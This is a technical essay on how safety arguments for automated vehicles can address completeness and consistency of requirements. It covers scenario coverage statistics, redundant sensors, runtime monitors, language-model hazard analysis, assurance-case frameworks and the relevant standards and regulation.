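Hauer and colleagues used four sets of frequencies, three of which were fictional. They also warn that recording more driving helps only in the right places, since driving across flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the test to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into categories. To rule out a missing category with a probability of 0.001 at 95% confidence, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. Their data set of about 14,000 scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but incomplete with 253.

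This result is compatible with the finding by Hauer and colleagues that the number of known types made no difference, although Roßberg and colleagues present the two as contradictory. A finer division creates categories rarer than the imaginary one, and those take longest to collect. The same thing happened in the one experiment by Hauer and colleagues that included very rare known types.

Developers could make their data look complete by using fewer categories, but a gentle lane change and a dangerous one might then fall into the same category. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for choosing the number of categories. They also balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right were about equally common, so the frequencies don't match those of real traffic. Each scene contains only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so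 a mattress on the road could never form its own category.

Other methods start from descriptions that people choose. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measure whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the relevant aspects of the ODD. Roßberg and colleagues object that such methods depend on tags chosen by experts and cannot detect a scenario that no tag describes. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) generates synthetic critical scenarios from recorded motorway traffic. These can include dangerous combinations of speeds and gaps that do not appear in the recordings, but they are unlikely to include a mattress on the road.

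### Surprises that may never run out

The same 0.25% chance of a surprise could come from 250 unseen types that each make up one encounter in 100,000, or from 25,000 unseen types that each make up one in 10 million. After another 100 days and 100,000 encounters, the shuttle would have met about 63% of the 250 types but only 1% of the 25,000.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used similar arithmetic to question whether developers can make a vehicle safe by driving it and fixing the failures that appear. The table compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drive a billion test miles.

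| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance between surprises of one type** | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| **Types met during testing** | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| **Result of fixing every type met** | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The vehicle with 100,000 types of surprise has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very rare types together make up a large share of all surprises. A billion miles of testing and about 1,000 repairs improve it by 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that fixing known failures may never be enough, so a vehicle may need to cope with situations nobody foresaw.

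Koopman put a question mark after the claim that the real world has such a distribution. Developers can check the claim by counting the types of surprise that appear only once in their own records. Each imaginary vehicle would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 types of surprise, almost none would have occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that would be new to the developers would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 types, about 990 would have occurred once, and the estimate would be roughly 99%.

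Koopman explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many rare situations are combinations of familiar things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. A vehicle should stop in both cases. It can drive on from the fixed sign once the pedestrian has crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Counting objects would not reveal anything new in either scene. Koopman adds that retraining on a newly discovered case does not always correct the behaviour, and suspects that end-to-end learning makes such corrections harder.

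A heavy tail does not necessarily make a vehicle more dangerous than a human driver, who also meets situations for the first time. Per million miles, Waymo reports 0.29 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 1.61 for its human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reaches the same overall conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

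Koopman accepts that nobody can catch every rare case, and thinks developers are easily a decade away from catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they can do it at all. Waymo's figures make that view look too pessimistic for ordinary crashes in the cities it serves. They are weaker evidence about very rare disasters, or about how the cars would perform without help from remote staff.

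### How far a vehicle would have to drive

Developers could skip the types and measure collisions directly. If collisions happen independently at an average of one every m kilometres, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−D/m). To show with 95% confidence that the average distance is at least m, developers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

D = m × ln 20 ≈ 3m

A University of York article uses a figure of 3.85 million km between collisions, taken from German crash statistics, to calculate a required test distance of about 11.6 million km without a collision. One shuttle driving 250 km a day would need 127 years to cover that distance. A single collision during the test would raise the required distance to about 18 million km.

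A large fleet can drive that far. IIHS reports that Waymo's cars drove 20.9 million miles, or nearly 34 million km, without a driver in Phoenix in 2024. But the cars had to be in service already to cover that distance, and the York article notes that testing starts again whenever developers change the function or its environment. Deaths are also much rarer than collisions. Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation that using fatal accidents to demonstrate safety on German motorways would take 6.61 billion km of driving.

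Simulation reduces the cost of each kilometre, but developers still cannot cover the required distance. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts that distance into a number of scenarios and estimates that developers can simulate only about a tenth of them. Poddey and colleagues argue that no fixed distance is sufficient proof, because test drives cannot represent every rare event that matters.

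*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that developers could support stronger claims by combining test driving with other kinds of verification, but it leaves open how to do this in a statistically sound way.

### BMW's argument from redundant sensors

BMW tried to answer that question for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method, with numbers chosen for illustration. In one example, a vehicle stopped between two lanes partly blocks the way. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours, and a tenth of the resulting collisions would be fatal. If BMW allows one death in a billion hours from this situation, the car may fail to react only once in 2 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take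 about 2 million trials without a failure.

The framework instead uses three separate channels, based on a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. The car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them request it, so one blind sensor cannot prevent braking and one false alarm cannot cause it. If the channels fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is

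p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

In another of the framework's examples, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them respectively. To allow for luck, the engineers add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters. This gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 91,000 encounters. Testing the whole car without looking inside it would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so redundancy cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

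This argument relies mainly on the assumption that the three channels miss pedestrians independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is lying down, and all three channels miss such people because their developers trained them only on upright people. The car then fails about once in 9,000 encounters, ten times as often as calculated. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 recorded encounters includes anyone lying down, so the engineers would probably not notice the problem.

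They also cannot rule out shared failures with only a little driving. If two channels miss the same person, the whole system fails, so showing that this is rare enough takes as many encounters as testing the whole system. Poddey and colleagues raised this objection to such arguments in 2019, writing that even a certain level of independence is harder to demonstrate than the original test distance.

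BMW has other evidence for independence. Its three sensors work on different physical principles, its engineers trained the channels on separate data, and its validation includes an analysis of dependent failures. The car also monitors for extreme weather, which could affect all three sensors, and hands over control or stops if it detects any. These are good reasons to expect few shared failures from known causes such as rain, but weaker reasons to expect few from causes nobody has considered. The hundredfold reduction should not count as a measured result until engineers have accounted for dependence.

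According to the framework, no known method can be said to identify every hazard, but BMW makes the search easier by first listing only features that affect the consequences of bad behaviour. Rain makes late braking more likely, but the framework treats the resulting collision as the same in rain and sunshine. Analysts can therefore identify the hazard "brakes too late behind a stopped vehicle" without listing every kind of weather that could cause it.

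Analysts sometimes leave out a requirement deliberately because they estimate that the risk is low enough to accept. German motorways had one reported case of a falling tree in ten years, and BMW's analysts cautiously assume one every five years. They estimate that a tree would fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted, the rate of severe injuries would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They accept this rate and write no requirement for falling trees. Unlike an oversight, this decision rests on an estimate that reviewers can check and test against field data.

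### Monitoring assumptions during operation

After launch, developers can keep checking the assumptions behind the estimate they accepted. Poddey and colleagues propose deriving a monitor from each identified assumption. When a monitor detects a problem, the system either recovers and returns to normal operation or degrades, meaning it does less or stops. The table applies this to the shuttle.

| Assumption | Monitor | Immediate response | Later change |
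|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody enters the path less than 13.1 m ahead** | Record how far away each person is on entering the path | Slow down on that stretch | Repair the fence or lower the speed limit |
| **The brakes slow the shuttle as commanded** | Compare measured and commanded deceleration | Reduce speed and leave more room | Service the brakes or revise the friction limits |
| **Objects classified as bushes are bushes** | Check whether they move | Treat a moving bush as a person | Add the recording to the detector's training and tests |

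The detector's own confidence score would be a poor monitor for the third assumption, because the detector may classify a person in a carnival costume as a bush with high confidence. A laser scanner that tracks movement can provide evidence against that classification without identifying the object.

The monitors also rely on assumptions, for example that dirt has not covered the laser scanner. Poddey and colleagues propose that developers add these to the list, derive monitors and responses for them, and repeat the process until a round produces no new assumptions. This makes the set self-consistent, but it cannot reveal an assumption that nobody noticed at the start.

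Developers can reduce that problem by also monitoring the safety constraints. The shuttle could record each time it brakes harder than R2's limit or passes within half a metre of anything. Such a record shows that something went wrong even if every known assumption held. Poddey and colleagues describe the assumptions and constraints as two barriers, because an enforced constraint can still prevent harm after an assumption fails. If neither kind of monitor detects a deviation, developers may learn of it only when someone gets hurt.

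Koopman's 2018 talk describes an architecture that enforces constraints in this way. A complex "doer", which may use machine learning, proposes actions, and a simple "checker" triggers a safety response if the vehicle leaves a region that engineers have specified as safe. Engineers can make this region smaller than necessary to keep the checker simple. The checker can work without interpreting an unexpected event, but it needs correct information about where the vehicle is and what surrounds it.

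### Leaving the ODD and reaching a safe state

Some monitors check the conditions that define the ODD. In the BMW framework's example, the car prompts the driver to take over when it rains, when the traffic jam clears, and before roadworks or the motorway exit. If the driver does not respond within a set time, or if the car detects a fault that prevents it from continuing safely, it makes a controlled stop in its lane. Stopping in a lane is easier to justify in a traffic jam, where everyone is moving slowly, than on an open motorway, so the narrow ODD also makes this fallback safer.

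Robotaxis have nobody on board to take over, so their operators use remote staff as well as automatic stops. Koopman's 2026 article sets out four conditions for this to work:

- The vehicle has to recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the vehicle to resolve it.
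- The operator has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare enough.

Recognising the need for help is the hardest of these to guarantee, because learned software is often overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A robotaxi that mistakes floodwater for a shallow puddle will not call for help. A remote assistant can also take tens of seconds to understand the situation, which is too long when a pedestrian has just stepped into the road. Remote help therefore suits a vehicle that has already stopped or slowed down, and the vehicle still needs its own response to sudden danger.

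### Turning field reports into requirements

When a monitor reports a problem, the developers have to work out whether an assumption, the software or a requirement was at fault. If people are entering the shuttle's path through a hole in the fence, the developers can repair the fence or choose a speed that is safe without it. If every assumption held and the software worked as specified but someone was still in danger, they have to change the requirements and check the new ones for conflicts with the old.

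Koopman wants companies to do this the first time they see a rare case, whether or not anyone was hurt. A near miss provides much of the same information as a collision. As an immediate response, BMW's framework allows the system to be deactivated temporarily on certain stretches of road, which requires no new driving software. Engineers then have time to find the cause.

A permanent repair is slower because every update must go through the safety process again. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026) examines this conflict between speed and safety. In DevSafeOps, developers repeatedly release software, watch how it performs and improve it, analysing safety in each round. The thesis includes interviews with practitioners and proposes ways to speed up safety analysis, coding and the collection of training data.

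One proposal is to create test scenes for events too rare or dangerous to record. Engineers reconstruct a real scene from images, using a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, and then edit it. The shuttle's developers could place a person on the wet leaves beside their own bus stop and test the detector before anyone slips there. They would still have to think of that case or find it in a field report.

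### Language models as hazard analysts

Developers could use a language model to suggest such cases. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, built a chain of prompts that turns a description of a vehicle function into safety requirements. It is designed to support the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, and also looks for redundant and contradictory requirements. Experts from several companies scored and commented on successive versions, and a team at one company then evaluated the finished prototype's efficiency. The researchers wanted to help engineers keep up with frequent changes that can make them revise the requirements.

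Expert review is a reasonable way to find hazards that a model has invented or described badly, because reviewers can see them in the output, but it is much less reliable for finding omissions. A reviewer who reads a long, plausible list may stop looking for what is missing, as people did in Fischhoff's experiment with incomplete fault trees. A more demanding test would have experts write their own list before seeing the model's.

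Suppose the experts find 40 hazards for the shuttle and the model finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The experts reject three of the model's six additions as invented, so the model has contributed three real hazards and missed 16. It has 27 real hazards on its list, and the experts found 24 of those, or 89%. If they were equally good at finding all other hazards, their 40 would also be 89% of the total:

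40 × 27 / 24 = 45

The combined list contains 43 hazards, so about two would still be missing. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, just as BMW's calculation depends on independent sensors. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including published hazard analyses, so a model will probably find the same obvious hazards as the experts and miss many of the same obscure ones. The lists would then overlap too much, and the real number of missing hazards would be higher than two.

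Field recordings could make the model's list less dependent on what people have already written. Nouri's thesis uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to connect operation on the road with the design phase. A model given the shuttle's recordings might detect people stepping through the hole in the fence even if the hole appeared in no hazard analysis. Engineers would then have to confirm that the hole exists and decide what the shuttle should do about it.

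## Putting completeness and consistency into a safety argument

The shuttle's developers now have a model of the street, a list of hazards, solver results, an estimate of how often surprises occur, and monitors for their assumptions. They still have to combine all this into an assurance argument that a reviewer outside the company can follow and challenge. The argument can rest on five premises:

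1. The environment model contains every factor that matters to harm.
2. The analysts have examined every class of situation in the model for hazards.
3. Every hazard has a requirement that keeps its risk within its share of the overall limit.
4. The shuttle can meet all the requirements together.
5. When the street departs from the model, the shuttle or its operator notices and responds in time.

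The argument needs premise 5 because the developers cannot prove premise 1 in an open context. They have to settle for a weaker version of premise 1, that situations outside the model are rare, and rely on premise 5 for the ones that occur.

How much risk remains depends on both. Suppose the shuttle meets 2.5 new types of encounter a day, one in 1,000 of these is dangerous, and the shuttle and its operator deal safely with 90% of the dangerous ones. The expected number of harmful surprises is

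2.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00025 a day

This is about one every 11 years for a single shuttle, but one every 40 days for a fleet of 100. The developers can estimate the 2.5 from their records. The other two figures are guesses, because the developers have no sample of dangerous situations they failed to think of.

### What can support each premise

| Premise | Possible evidence | What remains an assumption |
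|---|---|---|
| **1. Complete model** | Standard ODD attributes, causal graphs, Good–Turing estimates | Nothing important is missing from the model |
| **2. Every class analysed** | STPA, a table tracing each class to its hazards | The analysts recognised the hazards they were looking at |
| **3. Risk within the limit** | Risk budgets, simulation, tests of the detector | The test data resemble the street |
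| **4. Requirements compatible** | SMT solvers, realizability checks | The formulas mean what the requirements mean |
| **5. Departures handled** | Assumption monitors, tests of emergency stops, field data | A departure has some effect that a monitor can detect |

Premise 2 is easy to overstate. A tracing table can show that analysts considered the class "after a collision", but the only hazard in that row might be "blocks traffic", addressed by R3, the rule about pulling over. The row would look complete even though it omits the danger to the person under the shuttle.

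Premise 3 is hardest to support for learned components. The developers have to turn "stop for people" into requirements on a detector and its training data, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little systematic work on how to do this. Such detectors also learn from labelled examples, and labelling can be inconsistent. In an experiment the paper cites, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their own earlier labels. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but if labellers disagree about a person half hidden behind a van, the inconsistent labels affect both the detector's training and the test meant to reveal its mistakes. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend specifying the component partially and monitoring it during operation.

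Premise 4 can have the strongest evidence, because a solver can prove it for a given set of formulas and a given world model, but the proof applies only to that set. Each requirement the developers add to support premise 3 can create a new conflict, as R4 did with R3, so they have to repeat the check after every change.

### Arguing that a vehicle handles its own limits

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* works out part of an argument for premise 5. Its example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves the ODD, and three further claims support it:

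- The truck correctly determines the conditions that define its ODD, such as the type of road and the amount of snow.
- It recognises from these conditions that it has left the ODD.
- It then carries out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

The general template behind the example did not include the claim about the manoeuvre, so a truck that recognised a blizzard and kept driving would have satisfied both of the template's claims. The researchers added the missing claim when they applied the template to the truck, and they use the omission to show that a template can itself be flawed.

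The developers can keep testing these claims after launch with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, a claim may no longer hold. For the truck, one indicator is how often it fails to detect heavy snowfall, and another is how often an emergency manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. If the truck misses too much snow, the developers might correct the threshold, narrow the ODD or change the sensors, and revise the argument to match.

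This example covers only part of premise 5. Snow is already in the truck's model, so the developers know what to measure. For conditions they have never thought of, they still depend on monitoring the safety constraints.

### Three published structures

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence research laboratory. To support the claim that requirements are complete, they argue that it is both necessary and sufficient to consider three subjects:

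- hazards specific to the system
- safety legislation, policy and standards
- other laws and principles that can affect safety, such as data protection and fairness

The evidence includes a matrix that maps requirements to every known hazard, a second matrix for compliance with each standard, and proof that the analysts were suitably qualified.

"Sufficient" is too strong if it means that developers who consider all three subjects will have a complete set of requirements, because they could still overlook R4. It is more plausible if it means that any safety requirement would belong under one of the three headings. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves write that completeness is difficult to claim with absolute assurance except in trivial cases, and that a developer can comply with every standard it has identified without knowing whether those standards cover everything they should.

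*Toward a Harmonized Approach* divides the argument differently. A product argument covers the vehicle, and a process argument covers the organisation that builds it, including how it follows standards and the law. A context argument explains the ODD, the intended behaviour and the company's terminology to outsiders. A soundness argument covers how the developers addressed doubts about the rest of the case, for example through independent reviews.

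The soundness argument gives reviewers a definite place to look for doubts about premise 1, but the paper describes its contents only briefly and calls for more research on it. The paper also uses "sound" in an unusual way. In logic, a sound argument is valid and has true premises. In the paper, an argument is sound if experts in the field judge that its developers have reduced the remaining uncertainty enough, so an argument with a false premise could count as sound.

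Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, places more emphasis on challenging the argument. Developers may use only five kinds of reasoning step, such as dividing a claim into parts or calculating a value, and they justify a step with a "side claim". They also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, and must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe.

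*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. It replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. Most of the five-premise argument therefore has to fit inside the side claim.

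To avoid omissions, one approach divides the safety case into 15 stages of the product's life, from collecting requirements to updating vehicles in service. Each stage covers five factors: people, machines, methods, materials and the working environment. Each factor gets one subcase of its own and another for how well the developers have measured it, which makes at least 150 subcases (15 × 5 × 2).

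The scheme makes it hard to forget a stage of the work, but a developer could complete all 150 subcases and still omit R4. The published parts of the case use a review report as their evidence that the high-level requirements for the ODD are complete and correct. The tables of claims and evidence contain no defeaters, even though defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

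All three structures give consistency much less attention than completeness. Bloomfield and colleagues list it among a dozen qualities of well-defined requirements that experts check by review. Chen and colleagues make it part of requirements analysis, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* has no separate branch for it. Expert reviewers could easily miss a three-way conflict like the one between R5, R6 and R7 beside the parked van. Developers would do better to state consistency as a separate claim, with the solver's results and the world model as evidence.

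### A defeater for the environment model

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. A reviewer could raise one of each against the claim that the shuttle's model contains every factor that matters:

- **Rebutting:** The model has no variable for posture, so it leaves out people lying in the road.
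- **Undercutting:** The analysts overlooked posture, so they have probably overlooked other factors too.

The developers can answer the rebutting defeater by adding posture to the model, analysing the new classes, writing a requirement to detect people lying down, and testing the detector with dummies in many positions. Once the test results are good enough, this reason for thinking the claim is false no longer applies.

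The undercutting defeater is much harder to answer. Experts at workshops for the Adelard project raised a similar one, that it is impossible to identify all hazardous events. The suggested mitigation was to use simulation to look for accident sequences. Simulation can find sequences that nobody had foreseen. For example, it could combine a human driver, a pedestrian and a robotaxi in the way that led to the Cruise accident. But it can combine only things that someone has programmed into it.

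The defeater therefore remains, and the developers have to accept it openly as a residual risk. They can limit that risk by running the shuttle slowly on one mapped route and by reporting how often it encounters something new. They should also weaken the claim from "the model contains every factor" to "the factors it leaves out cause less than a stated amount of harm". Even the weaker claim is unlikely to reach indefeasible confidence, because credible new information, such as the arrival of rental scooters in April, could overturn it.

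The fraction of defeaters eliminated is a poor measure of confidence in an argument. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe an earlier proposal in which eliminating three of five defeaters gives a confidence of 3/5, and they warn that this does not mean 60% confidence. The shuttle's developers have eliminated one defeater of two. They could raise their score to 9/10 by listing eight trivial defeaters and eliminating them all, without addressing the remaining one, which matters most.

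### Putting doubt into numbers

Herd and Burton propose a more careful way to quantify doubt about test results. They use subjective logic, a form of probability theory in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If a test produces r successes and s failures, then

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

More tests therefore reduce the uncertainty, whatever their results.

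They trained a neural network to recognise German traffic signs and focused on signs for roadworks, where an automated driving function would have to return control to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 such signs, a recall of about 98%. The formulas give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

This opinion corresponds to a range of plausible values for the true recall. Herd and Burton report a 95% confidence interval of 95.6% to 99.1%, but these limits match a 99% interval. The 95% interval for the same counts is about 96.2% to 98.9%. The difference is small, but it could affect whether a component meets a target of 96%.

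They then reduce their trust in the measurement to allow for other weaknesses. If b′, d′ and u′ are an opinion about how trustworthy the measurement is, the discounted opinion is

b_new = b′ × b, d_new = b′ × d, u_new = d′ + u′ + b′ × u

Any doubt about the measurement thus becomes uncertainty about the result. The first doubt concerns calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The network was well calibrated, with a b′ of 0.995, but the uncertainty still rose from 0.004 to about 0.01, the same as if the test had used only about 200 signs.

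The other doubt is about coverage, the share of the listed combinations of weather, light and road conditions that the data include. Herd and Burton calculated the effect of different coverage values but did not measure the actual coverage.

| What the calculation takes into account | Lower limit for recall |
|---|---|
| **Number of signs tested** | 95.6% |
| **Number of signs and calibration** | 94% |
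| **The same, with 99% coverage** | 91% |
| **The same, with 90% coverage** | 70% |

Suppose the safety requirement is a recall of at least 95%. The measured recall of 98% meets this requirement, and so does the lower limit based on the number of signs. When calibration is included, the lower limit falls below 95%, even though the network is unchanged.

The 70% in the last row means that the developers know too little about the missing conditions to rule out that the network will miss three signs in ten, not that they expect it to. The calculation covers only conditions on the list, so the method measures some of the doubt about premise 3 but none about premise 1.

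Herd and Burton call their work preliminary. They write that researchers still have to test how well these distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty, and that much of the evidence in a safety argument is not numerical. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to evaluate safety requirements directly. They point out that it is often unclear how metrics for learned functions relate to those requirements or how to choose suitable targets.

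### Confirmation bias

The company that wants to sell a vehicle usually writes its safety argument, and people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Collecting evidence before formulating the argument can make this worse. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* describes how developers who work in this order tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. It links this bias to serious accidents and cites the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Chen and colleagues, drawing on a white paper by Leveson, add that engineers sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made. One of the seven authors on the paper by Chen and colleagues works for Wayve, which shows how close the people writing an argument often are to the product, though it does not make the paper wrong.

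Putting numbers on doubts does not remove the problem, because someone still chooses which doubts to count. In the traffic-sign example, leaving out the 99% coverage figure raises the lower limit from 91% to 94%. A developer under pressure to meet a target would therefore have a reason to treat coverage as someone else's responsibility.

Supporters of assurance arguments reply that developers can start the argument at the same time as the design and use it to decide what evidence to collect. Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe, and check whether the original argument still holds. Herd and Burton also describe a scoring method by Ayoub and colleagues in which assessors rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is. All of these methods depend on the people who carry them out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that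 if a review panel is weak, there is reason to doubt the defeaters it found as well.

Performance indicators with thresholds fixed before launch are probably the best protection, because the developers cannot choose the results. The developers have to publish the thresholds or give them to a regulator. Otherwise, they could quietly relax them later. Bad results arrive only after the vehicles are on the road, so indicators can't replace independent review before launch. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are similarly cautious in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They expect a combination of improved methods to go some way towards reducing the gaps in assurance between AI-based and conventional systems.

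### What standards and the law require

Besides ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, developers of automated vehicles can draw on three newer documents:

- **UL 4600**, whose current edition dates from 2023, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, but *Toward a Harmonized Approach* points out that it provides no process for constructing one.
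- **ISO/TS 5083**, a technical specification from 2025, covers vehicles that drive themselves without constant human supervision. It extends from design to monitoring, incidents and updates after launch, which makes it relevant to premise 5.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, a publicly available specification from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured safety argument throughout the system's life and for checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data, which bear on premise 3.

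None of these can test for absolute completeness in an open context, so assessors have to judge whether a developer has done enough. Developers also have no agreed list of standards to follow. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* describes the standards as changing quickly and sometimes competing with one another, and it asks developers to justify their selection. A developer who claims to have met all relevant standards therefore also has to argue that the selection is complete.

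The law mostly requires a safety argument and leaves its structure to the manufacturer. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 requires one for type approval of automated vehicles. A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. It also relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

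Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for outcomes by requiring ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Because people rarely end up under vehicles, a shuttle without R4 might compare well with such drivers on statistics but badly on behaviour.
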